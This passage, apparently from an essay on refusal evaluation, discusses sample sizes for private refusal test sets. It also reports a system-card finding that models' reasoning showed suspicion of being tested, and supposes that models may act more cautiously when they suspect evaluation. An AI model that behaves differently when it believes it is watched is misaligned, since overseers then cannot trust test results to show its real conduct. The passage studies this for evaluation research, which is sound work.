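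The equivalent test for refusal would be to write new requests by the same procedure as an old set, keep them private, and compare the scores. The private set has to match the public one in subject and bluntness, or the comparison will measure those differences instead. Each set also needs about 430 independent prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 95% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level. JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests, is too small for this, and AdvBench probably is too, because it contains near-duplicates.

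A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected they were being evaluated. It found such signs in 8.83% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI compares tests where a model reasons about how it will be graded to tests that have leaked into its training.

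These were ordinary coding tasks, and a one-line demand for a guide to committing a crime, with no context, is probably much easier to recognise as a test. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, they could refuse the original wording of a prompt set more often for that reason alone, and refuse a softened request less often because it looks more like something a real user would send. Researchers could check this in models whose reasoning they can read, by comparing how often the models mention a test in response to each wording and examining whether their refusals depend on it.
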